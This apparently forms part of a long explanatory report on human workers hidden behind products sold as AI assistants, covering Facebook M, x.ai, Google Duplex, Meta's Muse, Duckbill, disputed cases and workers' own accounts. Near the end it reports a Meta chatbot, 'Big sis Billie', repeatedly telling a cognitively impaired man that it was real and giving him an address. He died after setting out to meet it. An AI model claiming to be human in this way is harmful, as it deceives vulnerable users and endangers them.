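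Participants can also misjudge the product that the model stands in for. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate a specialised chatbot that did not exist yet, and did not intend GPT-4 to become that chatbot. A participant who thinks she is trying the new product is learning how GPT-4 behaves under the researchers' instructions. If a company later builds the product on a cheaper, weaker model, she will expect too much of it. The model can also appear to have abilities that the researchers have not built. For example, a language model acting as a travel assistant could confirm a hotel booking without being connected to any hotel.

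Researchers also lose some control when they use a real model. Collins describes a study in which Buçinca and colleagues simulated an AI that recognised ingredients in pictures of meals. They made it right exactly 75 percent of the time because they wanted to choose how often and how it failed. A language model makes its own mistakes, so researchers who need particular errors may still have to write the answers themselves.

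Wizards also remain common in robot research, according to *Unpacking Lived Experiences of Wizards of Oz* (2026). A robot's operator may have to control its movements as well as its words, and a language model that only writes text can't control the movements.

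## Assistants on the market that handed work to people

Participants in a Wizard-of-Oz study usually find out by the end of the session that a person was operating the system. Customers of commercial assistants have found out from launch announcements, engineers' blog posts, reporters and leaked messages, often after using the service. Most of the work companies passed to people was phone calls, scheduling and errands.

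### Facebook M

Facebook disclosed the human staff behind its assistant M when it announced the product in August 2015. M was part of the Messenger app, and a limited group of users in California could ask it to buy a present, book a restaurant or plan a trip. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, wrote that people trained and supervised M's artificial intelligence. These "M trainers" took over when the software could not handle a request.

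David Marcus of Facebook told users that people helped run its assistant, M, but Jessi Hempel reported in Wired at the launch that users would not know whether a computer or a human trainer had helped them. Users therefore knew not to credit the software with everything M did, but they couldn't tell how much of it the software had done. They also knew that a person might read their requests.

Arik Sosman, a software developer, described in November 2015 trying to catch a trainer at work. By his account, M kept telling him it was an AI, so he got it to make a phone call and heard a human voice. One developer's story is weak evidence about users in general, but if M's replies did describe it as an AI while a trainer was typing them, they undercut Facebook's announcement.

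Paul notes that media reports later said people carried out around 70 percent of M's tasks. That figure is weakly supported. The Verge reported in January 2018 that one person familiar with M thought it had never automated more than 30 percent of its work, which would make 70 percent the minimum human share. Facebook closed M that month, saying it had started the project to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant and had learned a lot.

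The one difference Siegler sees between M and Muse is that people now believe AI can do such errands by itself. In 2015, a user who got something complicated from M had good reason to suspect a trainer, because she knew of no software that could have done it. In 2026, software often can, so the same success no longer suggests that a person did the work. Hidden operators therefore become harder to detect as AI improves, even if companies do no more to hide them.

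### x.ai

The New York start-up x.ai sold a scheduling assistant that it presented as artificial intelligence. The assistant was called Amy Ingram, or Andrew Ingram for customers who preferred a man's name, and both names have the initials A.I. When a customer copied Amy into an email, Amy wrote to the other person to agree on a time to meet.

In April 2016, Ellen Huet of Bloomberg reported that people were working shifts of up to 12 hours to help run x.ai and a competing service, Clara. At x.ai, they checked how the software had interpreted phrases in emails, such as a proposed time or place. If they corrected a mistake before x.ai's assistant, Amy, replied, the customer took their work for the software's, but a mistake corrected after the reply was still visible to the customer.

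Dennis Mortensen, who founded x.ai, talked publicly about the company's trainers, so a customer who followed the technology press could have known about them. But the people Amy emailed had not chosen the service, and they received a polite message from a sender with a first name and a surname. Some took Amy for a human assistant.

Two people in the same email exchange could hold opposite beliefs about who was arranging a meeting, and both could be partly wrong. The customer thought that only software was handling it, while her guest thought that a secretary was. If a trainer had quietly corrected a date, the customer would overestimate AI. The guest would learn nothing about AI, because she didn't know it was involved.

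The events-software company Bizzabo bought x.ai in 2021, and the scheduling service closed later that year. Reporters wrote mostly about what the job was like for the trainers, and there is little record of what customers thought Amy could do.

### Google Duplex

Google demonstrated Duplex in May 2018 by playing recordings in which the software phoned a hair salon and a restaurant. In an accompanying blog post, two Google engineers explained that Duplex could recognise when a task was too difficult and would then signal to a human operator, who could complete the call. Google therefore disclosed the human fallback from the start, but in a technical post that someone using Duplex to book a table was unlikely to have read.

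A year later, Brian X. Chen and Cade Metz of The New York Times tried the service on more than a dozen restaurants. They got four bookings, and people had made three of them. Google told them that people placed about 25 percent of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15 percent of the calls that software had started. Fifteen percent of the remaining 75 is about 11, so people took part in roughly 36 of every 100 calls. The Verge (2024) reported that humans had made a quarter of the calls, which leaves out the calls where people stepped in.

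The reporters found a higher share, three out of four, but four bookings are too few to contradict Google. If people took part in 36 percent of calls, a random sample of four would include at least three such calls about 14 percent of the time. The reporters also counted only successful calls, and people may have succeeded more often than the software did.

Google gave several reasons for having a person place the call, including uncertainty about whether a restaurant took reservations. This is fallback based on predicted failure. The software never handles these awkward cases, so even Google could not learn from those calls how the software would have performed.

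In one of the calls that Chen and Metz arranged, a waiter at a Thai restaurant in California mistook a human caller for a machine. The caller had an Irish accent, and the caller ID read "Google Assistant". When asked whether he was a robot, he laughed and said he was not. The waiter said afterwards that it had sounded perfectly human, as if praising a machine. Google then confirmed that the caller was a person in a call centre. He had told the truth, but the caller ID and Duplex's reputation convinced the waiter otherwise. Similarly, in Nasir and colleagues' experiment, most of the adults whose robot truthfully said that a person was operating it did not end up believing it.

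Google kept the service running after the reporting and went on to offer it in more countries. Schecter and colleagues used footage of it to make their fictitious AI teammate Vero believable. The footage helped hide Vero's human operators, although the service it showed also used human operators.

### Meta's Muse

Meta released its personal agent Muse in early September 2026, and by September 22 people had downloaded it more than 2.5 million times. In the days after the launch, it introduced one calling feature to the public and tested another, which involved the contractors, on its employees.

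The public feature lets a user tell Muse to phone a US business and book a haircut, ask whether something is in stock or get quotes for a job. Employees had been testing it since August, and Meta began releasing it gradually to users within days of the launch. On September 16, according to Koebler, the engineer Ryan Fox and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, both announced on X that the company was expanding the trial.

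That week, Meta also told employees that it had "added a human agent layer for calls to get completed". Muse could now pass a request to a trained contractor in a call centre, who made the call and handled the request. The user then received a transcript and a summary. Paul reports that Meta turned this on for half of its employees and let anyone who objected join an opt-out group. In the announcement, Meta described the product as confidential and asked employees not to share anything it produced.

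Some of the coverage lost this distinction. A user who read in AV Club's headline that Meta's AI gimmick was "just underpaid humans" could reasonably have concluded that a contractor had made her salon booking. The internal messages don't support that conclusion, nor do they show how many of the employees' calls went to contractors and how many the software made by itself.

Even inside Meta, the announcement did not reach everyone in time. One employee wrote about a tester who learned only after a call that the caller had been human, and who then worried about what they had shared. So a company can announce an operator to all its users and offer them a way out, and some may still not know about the operator when they decide what to say. Members of the public would have been much less likely to find out than these testers, who worked for Meta and could read its internal message board.

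One Meta employee warned that the company was "one bug away" from leaking unnecessary information to the callers. Meta replied that the contractors had had a lot of training to keep data safe, and an employee answered that training was not a security mechanism. Others pointed out that Meta had promoted Muse partly on its safeguards, which include a separate virtual computer for each user's agent and separate storage for passwords. Those measures keep users' data apart, but they don't keep the details of a call from the contractor who needs them to make it. One employee begged the company to make human calling a setting that users could choose.

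The defence of the test was that people succeeded more often than the software. The vice president in Meta's AI division said human callers had a success rate of up to 95 to 98 percent, based on some internal tests. She said the software's rate was lower but gave no figure, and she did not say how many calls the tests covered or how difficult they were. The range therefore roughly indicates what a good caller can do, but not how far behind the software was.

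Another employee asked Muse to negotiate his bill with an internet and cable company. He said the transcript showed the contractor making a racist reference during the call. The vice president apologised to him and promised that the contractor would not work on any Meta project again. Paul's account of the remark relies on this employee's post, but the apology suggests Meta accepted his claim.

That incident shows how an operator can damage the reputation of software. A user who believed that Muse had made the call would have read the transcript as evidence of a racist AI, although the model had nothing to do with the remark. She might have stopped using Muse or warned her friends, and Manoli and colleagues' experiments suggest that she would have thought worse of other AIs as well. Meta could trace the remark to one contractor and remove that person, but retraining the model would not have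 fixed the fault.

The vice president conceded that "it was a miss" to begin the test without proper disclosures, and said Meta had rolled the feature back for the time being. A company spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that the response from employees had been "overwhelmingly positive". He said Meta would release human calling only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures". The favourable response and the angry posts are compatible, since people who are content with a test have less reason to write about it or show the messages to a reporter.

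Meta continued to offer the calling feature to the public. On November 12, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reported that Muse could schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold for paying subscribers. The report is not evidence that contractors make these calls. If Meta keeps its promise, it will tell any subscriber whose call goes to a contractor.

The test has already made at least one success story hard to interpret. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, posted that Muse had called customer service for him, worked through the phone menu, waited on hold and resolved his problem. Koebler quotes the post alongside the news of the human callers. Shwartz Ziv wrote it around the time half of Meta's employees had the contractor feature, so either the software or someone in a call centre may have made the call. Readers on X would naturally have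 credited the software.

### When businesses refuse to talk to software

Meta brought in contractors both because the software was bad at conversation and because some people refused to talk to an AI. One employee reported trying to have Muse call his insurance company and wrote, "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI." According to Paul, the company turned on human calling to get around such problems. An assistant can therefore fail at a phone call without making a mistake, because the person who answers does not want to talk to it.

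Suppose that businesses hang up on 20 percent of AI callers, and that the software completes 90 percent of the remaining calls. It then succeeds 72 percent of the time. If Meta's engineers made the software perfect, it would still succeed only 80 percent of the time, and raising that rate further would require businesses to stop hanging up on AI callers. A human caller avoids both problems, and the user sees only a single high success rate.

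She would conclude from that record that the assistant is good at phone calls and that businesses are happy to deal with it. The second conclusion could do her more harm. If she switched to a rival assistant without operators and her insurer hung up on it, she would probably think the rival was incompetent, even though it might be the better software. She also wouldn't know which businesses refuse AI callers, whereas someone who had only used assistants without operators would have learned to call the insurer herself.

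The number of refusals can also change even if the AI stays the same. If a large insurer decided to accept or block AI callers, the success rate of every automated assistant would change. Developers need to know how many of their failures are refusals, because better models won't fix those. A service that routes difficult calls to people could record the reason for each handover and publish the records. Users would learn more from these than from an overall success rate.

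When a contractor calls a business, the staff are talking to a person, as they wanted. Only the user, who pays for the service, is wrong about who is making the call.

Websites also use tests called CAPTCHAs to keep out automated visitors. Сизов (2026), in *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів*, a Ukrainian article based on CNBC's reporting, says that the start-up Wajo AI has people handle phone calls and CAPTCHAs for its personal agent. Wajo's chief executive, Shivani Poddar, argues that people will stop using agents that can't complete their tasks. A user who sees such an agent get into a website might assume that software can now pass the test, or that the website allows software in.

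### Agents that hire people

CNBC reported in autumn 2026 that several start-ups had built human workers into their agents. A Bengali summary by bdnews24 (2026), whose title means roughly "People work behind the scenes to handle AI agents' confusion", opens with CNBC's example of an agent that seems to haggle with customer service over a television or internet bill, when a person is making the call.

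Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo, now runs one of these companies, Dazzle AI. She told CNBC that leading models are very good at finding home-repair services but can go wrong when booking and scheduling a new roof. Dazzle therefore checks their work and passes some tasks to contractors.

Сизов relays an example from Mayer in which a customer was using Dazzle for several repairs at once, including a broken window and a glass tabletop. The agent confused the two pieces of glass and tried to work out whether the tabletop would fit in the window. Dazzle's system flagged the task and passed it to a person, who resolved it within seconds. Mayer said the agent would have used a ridiculous amount of computing on the problem and might never have found a good answer.

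This is the kind of error that Dreyfuss and Raux found most damaging to people's opinion of a chatbot, because no person would make it. A customer who saw her agent measuring the tabletop for the window would know that it did not understand her house, and would check everything else it had arranged. If a contractor quickly fixes the error, she is spared the trouble but doesn't learn that she should check the rest. Mayer described the arrangement openly to a reporter, but that would help only customers who happened to read the interview, and it would not tell them when a contractor was taking over, as a notice on the screen would.

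Duckbill, another start-up, sells human work to companies that build agents. When an agent reaches a task it is likely to fail, it can send the task to Duckbill through an API, an interface that lets one program request a service from another. Duckbill breaks the task into small steps that an ordinary adult can do reliably and gives them to contractors. Meghan Joyce, Duckbill's chief executive, compares the business to Uber, where she used to work.

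Duckbill's *The Human API* illustrates this with a salon booking. The customer wants a particular stylist, Dana, on a weekday after 5:30. Software finds the salon and detects that customers can't book a specific stylist online. A person phones the salon, waits on hold for four minutes and gets an appointment for Thursday at 5:45. Software then updates the customer's calendar and reports the result to the client company's product. The human work happens only between the two software steps, where the customer is least likely to see it.

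The page also suggests how clients might profit from this. It predicts that competing products will soon reason equally well, and that "our AI actually finishes the job" will then be the only difference users notice. But a person finished the job in the page's example, so a client who used that slogan would encourage customers to credit the AI with a person's work, which is the same mistake a hidden operator causes.

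Duckbill's *The human API for AI agents* claims that the company raises an agent's completion rate from 60 to 95 percent. If so, its contractors complete 35 of every 40 tasks that the agent would have failed. The same page gives a resolution rate of 93 percent over more than 344,000 tasks. Both rates come from advertising that doesn't describe the tasks. But the claimed increase is close to the one in the earlier worked example of fallback, in which users came to believe that software with a 60 percent success rate succeeded about 95 percent of the time.

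The time a task takes might give users a clue that a person is involved. Duckbill reports a median time to resolve a task of less than four hours, which is long for a program but normal for a person with other calls to make. However, long waits are also normal for errands that depend on a clinic or an airline, so most users would probably attribute the delay to those businesses.

Duckbill is much more open with the customers of its own assistant. On its *how it works* page, it tells them that AI does the research and planning, and that a trained specialist takes over for phone calls and negotiations. It even promotes the specialist as a selling point, saying that AI is terrible at being firm with a landlord about a security deposit. The contractors may do much the same work for both groups of customers. Whether they are hidden operators depends on what the company between them and the user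 tells the user, so Duckbill could be honest with everyone it deals with and still supply hidden operators for another company's product.

If that company's agent decides task by task whether to call Duckbill, its own staff may also have only a rough idea of how often people finish the job, unless they check the records. They could then overestimate their software for the same reason their customers do.

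Agents can also hire people for work that nobody would attribute to software. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes RentAHuman, a website that connects agents with workers and has more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that supplies were low and paid someone to deliver beer. The people who received the beer could see who delivered it. That isn't possible over the phone, which is why so many of the cases where users were misled involve calls.

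### Two disputed cases

Popular claims that Amazon's Just Walk Out and the software company Builder.ai are examples of fake AI go beyond the evidence.

Amazon's Just Walk Out lets shoppers leave a store without going to a checkout. Cameras and sensors track what they take, and Amazon charges them afterwards. In April 2024, The Information reported that the system had needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in 2022, far more than Amazon's internal target, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on it. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said staff checked only a small minority of shopping visits and also labelled video to improve the system.

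The two statements may not be about the same thing. The Information's figure is for 2022, and the system could have improved by 2024. If some sales needed more than one review, 700 reviews would have covered fewer than 700 sales. The figure may also include labelling for training, which Amazon would not count as checking a visit. Only Amazon has the records needed to resolve this.

Neither side described workers in India watching shoppers live and ringing up their purchases, though many people took that from the story. Reviewing a recording after the shopper has left is different from operating the shop. But if a reviewer decided what went on the bill, a person completed the system's work, and a shopper who received a correct bill would have overestimated what the cameras could do. Amazon began removing the system from its own large grocery stores in 2024, but this does not confirm the reported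 review rate, because Amazon said that customers there wanted to see their spending as they shopped.

Builder.ai, a London company, sold custom apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha that helped customers specify what they wanted. In 2019, when the company was still called Engineer.ai, the Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers did most of the work the company attributed to AI. The company used the phrase "human-assisted AI". After it became insolvent in 2025, a claim spread online that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be Natasha.

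Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, interviewed former employees and rejected that claim. They told him that a small team had built real AI tools, while a much larger number of developers wrote customers' apps. Former employees have an interest in defending their work, but their account is more plausible. A developer can't write a program as fast as a language model, so customers would quickly have noticed a developer posing as Natasha.

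The weakness of the later story does not refute the 2019 report. A company can exaggerate how much it has automated without having anyone impersonate a machine. Builder.ai's customers waited weeks or months for an app, and some probably knew developers were involved and misjudged only how much they did. That is a milder mistake than believing Natasha wrote the whole app. Prosecutors and regulators have since pursued the founder of the shopping app Nate and the restaurant-technology company Presto over similar claims of automation.

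Exaggerated stories like these also mislead people. A reader may conclude that Just Walk Out's cameras did nothing, which is as wrong as believing they did everything. Far more people read about the system's human reviewers than ever shopped in one of the stores.

### How common the practice is, and what users expect

The reported figures can't be combined into an estimate of how much work hidden operators do, because each counts something different.

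| Service | Reported figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook M | Around 70% | Tasks that people carried out | Media reports, apparently from one unnamed person |
| Google Duplex | 25%, and 15% of the rest | Calls that people placed, and calls that they joined | Google |
| Muse employee test | Half | Employees who had the feature, not calls | Internal posts that Paul saw |
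| Duckbill | From 60% to 95% | Tasks completed without and with people | The company's advertising |
| Just Walk Out | 700 per 1,000 | Reviews per sale in 2022 | The Information; Amazon disputes it |

The cases are also a poor sample. The public knows about them because a company disclosed that it used staff, a worker talked to a reporter or employees leaked messages. A service with discreet contractors and satisfied customers would stay unknown, which makes the practice look rarer than it is. But reporters write about assistants with a call centre behind them and not about the many without one, which makes the practice look more common than it is. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Duckbill's 344,000 tasks suggest a substantial market for such work, but many may have come from customers who knew that a person would take over.

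Even less is known about what users came to expect. The direct evidence comes from a few individuals: a waiter who admired a machine without knowing it was a man, a developer who tried to find out whether people were behind M, and a tester who learned the truth too late. None of them had to predict what the software would do without human help. Sales and download figures don't show what users expected either, because a customer may keep using a service that works without having any view about how it works.

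Meta may have accidentally come close to running an experiment on carry-over that researchers have not yet run, when it gave human callers to half of its employees and then took them away. If it chose those employees at random, it could compare how often the two groups asked Muse to make calls after the rollback, how difficult those calls were, and how quickly people gave up after a failure. Employees who had become used to a contractor's success rate should at first have requested harder calls than their colleagues. The comparison would be imperfect because some employees opted out and all of them could read about the contractors in the news within days. But Meta would need only the assistant's ordinary usage records to make it, and other companies that have withdrawn their operators should have similar records.

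## What hidden workers report, and what users think they are telling a machine

The hidden workers behind an AI assistant read what its users write. Researchers have interviewed these workers or worked alongside them, and a few workers have published their own accounts. These reports are the best evidence of what operators do and what employers tell them to hide, but they are weaker evidence of what users expect, because workers see only users' messages and have to guess the expectations behind them.

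### Workers who may not know their own role

Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, spent five years studying people who do small paid tasks online. Their book *Ghost Work* (2019) draws on more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses from workers in the United States and India. It examines four platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk and a similar one that Microsoft runs for its own use.

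Most of the tasks Gray and Suri describe, such as labelling pictures of sofas to train a search engine, don't make the worker a hidden operator, but checking the identity of Uber drivers does. Uber asks drivers for selfies, and its software can suspend a driver who has just shaved off his beard because he no longer matches the photo on file. A worker, possibly in Hyderabad, then compares the two pictures before a timer runs out and decides whether the driver can collect his passenger. By their figures, this happens in about one of every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or 13,000 times a day.

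Gray and Suri write that consumers assume technology alone is serving them. But they interviewed and surveyed only workers and the businesses that hire them, and the passenger in their Uber example is imaginary. Many real passengers have probably never wondered how Uber checks its drivers. Those passengers won't overestimate AI because of the checks, though someone who thinks software recognised the shaved driver might.

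Workers can be as uninformed as users. For *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) collected 908 questionnaires from workers on a French platform, Foule Factory, and interviewed workers, platform owners and clients. They sort the work into preparing data for AI, verifying what AI has produced and impersonating AI. One worker had to circle tomatoes in pictures of salads and didn't understand why, since everyone knows what a tomato is. A worker who sees only such small pieces of a job can't tell whether a customer thinks a machine is doing it.

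For this reason, the clearest evidence of impersonation in the study came from people inside AI companies. An entrepreneur in Paris accused his competitors of sending supposedly automated work overseas and joked that Madagascar was the leader in French artificial intelligence. A student who had interned at a luxury travel start-up said that its automated recommendations also came from workers in Madagascar. Both had reasons to complain, since the entrepreneur was accusing his rivals and the student's internship had taught him no machine learning. A Social Science Research Council essay says that companies often hire people to impersonate chatbots, but it cites Tubaro and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

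The makers of Julie Desk, a French assistant that schedules meetings by email, were open about using human operators. According to a founder whom Tubaro and colleagues quote, they answered every request themselves for eight months before writing the software. Later the software handled 80 percent of requests correctly and people corrected the rest, but an operator still approved every reply before it went out. Customers therefore could not have discovered from the replies that the software got one request in five wrong.

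### The same company, mistaken both ways

The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky saw such an arrangement from the inside. *Working Algorithms* (Shestakofsky, 2018) draws on the 19 months he spent, starting in early 2012, at a San Francisco start-up he calls AllDone, which ran a website where people could find a plumber or a wedding photographer. He began as an intern and ended up directing customer support, so he wrote some of the workers' instructions. The job gave him unusually good access but also made him the boss of many of the people he was studying.

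AllDone's main job was to match each customer's request with suitable tradespeople, and contractors in the Philippines did this by hand. They deleted requests that looked fake, such as one from "Mickey Mouse", and chose which tradespeople the software would notify about the rest. As requests increased in the first half of 2012, the matching team grew from 30 people to 68. The engineers could have automated the matching, but they preferred to work on new features. Shestakofsky writes that users would never know people had made the matches.

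The company also had about 20 people in the Philippines answering more than 10,000 emails a week. They chose from dozens of prewritten replies, edited them if necessary and answered most messages within two hours. Some customers complained that a "robot" had replied.

AllDone's users could easily have credited software with matches that people had made using judgement, because users saw only an automatic notification. Some users also blamed software for emails that people had sent, because the emails repeated stock phrases and arrived very quickly. How human the work looked depended on the message's wording and timing, and hardly at all on how much of the work a person had done.

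AllDone had its staff talk to users directly when it needed their goodwill. In 2012 it replaced a popular subscription with a system that would charge some tradespeople up to ten times as much. Engineers emailed 11 of them about the change, and five replied negatively. Phone agents in the Las Vegas area then called nearly 100 others. Most were furious, but the agents persuaded most of them to try the new system. The company later called almost 5,000 of its best customers, and the calls brought every agent to tears. The email test was too small to show how much better the calls worked, but the chief engineer concluded that the change could not succeed by email.

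Gemma Newlands, who studies work and technology, found a similar pattern among companies that sell AI to other businesses. Her *Lifting the curtain* (2021) argues that these vendors regularly hide the people who prepare data, check results or impersonate the AI. When the client's own staff have to do some of the work, such as training the system on local data, the vendors admit that their AI needs human help. BI Norwegian Business School's *How artificial is artificial intelligence, really?* (2022) summarises the motives for hiding workers as attracting investment, keeping up the image of AI and avoiding awkward conversations about privacy.

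Newlands worked from published literature and case studies, which can show how vendors behave but not how common that behavior is. The argument also explains why disclosure tends to stop before it reaches the user. A vendor has to tell a client about the human workers if the client's staff must help train the system, but the client's customers can use the finished product without knowing about those workers.

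### Learning to sound like Brenda

The writer Laura Preston worked for about nine months from spring 2019 as a backup for Brenda, a chatbot that answered questions about rental apartments. In *Becoming a chatbot*, Preston (2022) describes around 60 operators, many of them poets and academics, who earned $25 an hour and took turns watching Brenda's conversations at all hours.

When someone texted a question, Brenda's software classified it and prepared a reply. An operator then had three minutes to change the reply before it went out. Usually the software had misclassified the question, and the operator corrected it with a click or two. If the software detected that it couldn't interpret a message, it marked the message HUMAN_FALLBACK and the operator wrote the answer.

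Operators had to keep Brenda cheerful, professional and on the subject of real estate. They could not say "I don't know", so when people asked about something missing from the database, such as the age of the appliances, operators suggested visiting the property to see if it met their needs. Preston once had to give this answer to a disabled person who asked whether an apartment was on the ground floor. When people asked whether Brenda was a bot, operators were supposed to answer "I'm real!" They could not write "I'm not a bot" because, according to their instructions, that is exactly what a bot would say.

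Brenda introduced herself as a leasing agent, and Preston's recruiter said that most people thought Brenda was human. They were making the opposite mistake from users who take an assistant's hidden operator for a machine. Someone offered to train as a live-in leasing agent, and a married man invited her to his beach house. Tenants with black mould or a collapsed ceiling sent her photographs because the landlord had given them no other number. They wrote as they would to a person who could help, but neither Brenda nor her operators could do anything about the damage.

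A supervisor advised Preston to get rid of persistent tenants by making Brenda more robotic, even repeating the same phrase if necessary. Preston also noticed that people were less likely to get personal when Brenda sounded odd, and, to save herself work, she stopped correcting Brenda's tone. In the laboratory experiment, people worried less about being judged when they thought they were talking to a machine, but that machine was attentive and asked about their lives. Brenda at her most robotic did not seem to understand what people said. People may confide in a machine only if it appears to follow what they are saying. Preston's observation is one tired worker's impression, but it shows that an operator can affect how much users reveal without telling them anything about who is there.

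### What Michael Geoffrey Asia saw

Preston earned the same however little people wrote to her. Michael Geoffrey Asia, who lived in Nairobi, earned five cents for every message he sent, so he had a reason to keep people talking. He had trained to work in air cargo but could not find a job in it, and began labelling data for AI companies. To earn more, he became a "chat moderator", playing invented romantic partners for paying strangers.

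In *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, Asia (2025) describes his own work for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own industry. He also interviewed seven colleagues. The advertisement for his job at New Media Services promised "interactive and creative communication" with customers and didn't mention romance. Once hired, he had to run three to five fake profiles at once. In one day he might pose as a lesbian student from California and a gay man from Florida.

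Several moderators could share a profile across shifts. Asia often took over a conversation that had been going on for days, and had to skim it quickly so that the user would not notice the change. He could not reveal anything true about himself, refuse a conversation or leave one that upset him. Each message had to reach a minimum length, and the company tracked how fast he replied and how long he kept users engaged. He typed "I love you" to strangers while his wife slept a few metres away, and because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement, he told her that he fixed servers.

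Users told him about their marriages, their divorces and their fear of dying alone. Some asked whether he was real, or asked questions that seemed designed to catch a bot. This made him suspect that they thought he was an AI companion, an automated character that people talk to as a friend or lover. He also suspected that the company was using his messages to train such characters. The preface to his testimony presents it as fact that he had to impersonate and train AI companions, but in the main text he describes both as suspicions and says the company never told him.

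| What Asia reports | How he knows |
|---|---|
| Moderators played invented people | He did it himself |
| Several moderators shared one profile | He took over conversations, and codes on the messages showed who had written which |
| Moderators had to hide the handovers from users | He had to do it himself, but did not know what users saw on their screens |
| Some users thought he was an AI | He suspected it because they asked if he was real |
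| The company used his messages to train AI companions | He suspected it because the company recorded and measured everything he wrote |
| Users had bought what they thought was an AI companion | He suspected it, and the company never confirmed or denied it |

The first three rows are eyewitness testimony. Asia wants to change the industry and is open about his anger, which could affect what he chose to emphasise. But it's hard to see why he would invent the rate per message or the codes, and he includes scenes that embarrass him.

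The suspicions are plausible, but what he saw has more ordinary explanations. Any company that pays by the message has to record and count messages. People on dating sites also have good reason to ask whether someone is real. In 2015, reporters found that Ashley Madison, one of the sites Asia thinks his users may have come from, had used software posing as women. A user who tested him may have hoped he was talking to a woman and worried that it was a bot. Nobody asked the people Asia wrote to what they believed, but most probably thought they had met a person, since the profiles had human names and life stories.

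The company also sometimes made its moderators prove that they were not bots. If it was selling an AI companion, it's not obvious why it would object to software writing the replies. But it might have wanted genuine human writing to train a model on, so the tests don't rule out Asia's theory. He had sunk so far into his roles that when the company asked him in one test to prove he was human, he found himself insisting that he was a real woman and describing his periods.

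Futurism reported the testimony as possible bad news for the 28 percent of Americans who it said had had an intimate relationship with an AI chatbot. That presents the least certain part of the story as its main finding. Understood's *Behind the Bot* (2026), a podcast episode with Asia, introduces him as one of tens of thousands of workers who teach AI to speak and simulate intimacy. He did label data for AI in his other jobs, but it is still unknown whether his love messages were used to train AI.

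### Attachment to a character that several people play

Asia's account shows that people will confide in a character whom strangers play in shifts. They told him things that went well beyond small talk, and some kept paying to continue. If a user grew attached to "Jessica", the attachment survived changes of moderator because each new one read the earlier messages and wrote in the same style. A consistent character and a record of past conversations were apparently enough to sustain the attachment, and software can provide both.

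The users might not have felt the same about software. They may have confided because they thought a woman in California was reading, and might have lost interest if they had learned that Jessica was automated. Asia's account has no comparison group of users who thought they were talking to software. The account also can't show how strong the bonds were. Moderators had to make users feel "heard and desired" to meet their targets, so they had good reason to notice signs that it was working, and could easily have forgotten users who got bored and left.

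These users also learned nothing false about AI if they believed that Jessica was a person. They were wrong about who loved them, which is arguably worse, but that would not lead them to expect too much of a chatbot. Any who thought they had bought an AI girlfriend would have made all the mistakes at once, by crediting software with Asia's tact, telling him things they meant for a machine, and mistaking an exhausted man's performance for a program that could never tire of them.

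His colleagues' accounts suggest that the performance also harmed the workers. One said that the job had damaged her morals and her work for her church. Another, whose partner had left and taken their two-year-old son, said that if any love was left, it might be in romantic films. Users who thought they were talking to a machine would have had no reason to wonder how the conversation affected anyone else.

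### Users who suspect a person behind the character

Some people believe that an automated companion is human. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. He exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He set off to meet Billie, fell on the way and later died of his injuries.

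That is an extreme case of believing in the character. A user can also accept that the character is invented and still suspect that the company's staff sometimes type its lines. No survey seems to have counted such users. Their suspicion would be hard to settle within the conversation, because asking whether the chatbot is a real person gets the same answer either way. Preston typed "I'm real!" on behalf of a bot, and Meta's software generated much the same claim without a human operator.

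Users also can't tell from a sudden change in tone whether a human is writing. A user who noticed a difference when Asia took over a profile would have been right to think that someone new was writing. But a fully automated character can also change overnight if the company updates its software. Users of the companion app Replika complained of this in February 2023, after the company restricted erotic conversations. A Replika user who had read Asia's testimony might have concluded that a new operator had taken over.

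These suspicions matter even when they are wrong. A user who suspects staff are present may hold back for fear of being judged, as people did in the laboratory when told someone was watching. She may also feel less alone. The two effects could cancel out in a survey of how much people like their companion, so a researcher would have to ask about the suspicion directly.

### People who read the conversation later

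Many more users have their words reviewed by a person than have a hidden operator answering them. In 2018, Tubaro and colleagues interviewed J., who had spent six months checking the French version of a large technology company's voice assistant. She listened to recordings, usually 3 to 15 seconds long, compared them with the assistant's transcriptions, corrected its mistakes and marked noises that might explain them. The company had not told users about people in her role, and J. objected strongly to the breaches of privacy the job involved.

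J. heard the recordings after the assistant had already responded, so her work affected users' privacy but not what they could learn about the software. Meta employees objected to Muse's human callers on privacy grounds. But J.'s case shows that removing live operators would not by itself stop people from hearing what users say.

Tubaro and colleagues point out that correcting errors in real time blurs the line between checking an assistant and impersonating it. The practical test is whether the person can change what the user receives. Julie Desk's operators could, because they approved each email before it was sent, but J. could not. Her corrections helped train later versions of the assistant, but any improvement in those versions was in the software itself.

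The public learned about such work in April 2019, when Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of people around the world listening to recordings from its Echo speakers to improve the Alexa assistant. Similar reports about Google and Apple followed that summer. The workers in these stories often talked to reporters because something had disturbed them, such as a recording that seemed to capture a crime or a couple having sex. Their accounts establish that people heard such things but are a poor guide to how often, since workers who heard only routine requests, such as questions about the weather, had little reason to talk to reporters.

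People who review chatbot conversations see longer and more personal material. In August 2025, contractors who worked on Meta's AI told Business Insider that they had read conversations in which people treated the chatbot as a friend, a therapist or a lover. Some chats contained names, phone numbers and photographs. The following month, Business Insider published an account by a former worker at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who had transcribed spoken conversations with its chatbot Grok. Many were sexual, and the worker felt like an eavesdropper because the users clearly did not understand that people would be listening.

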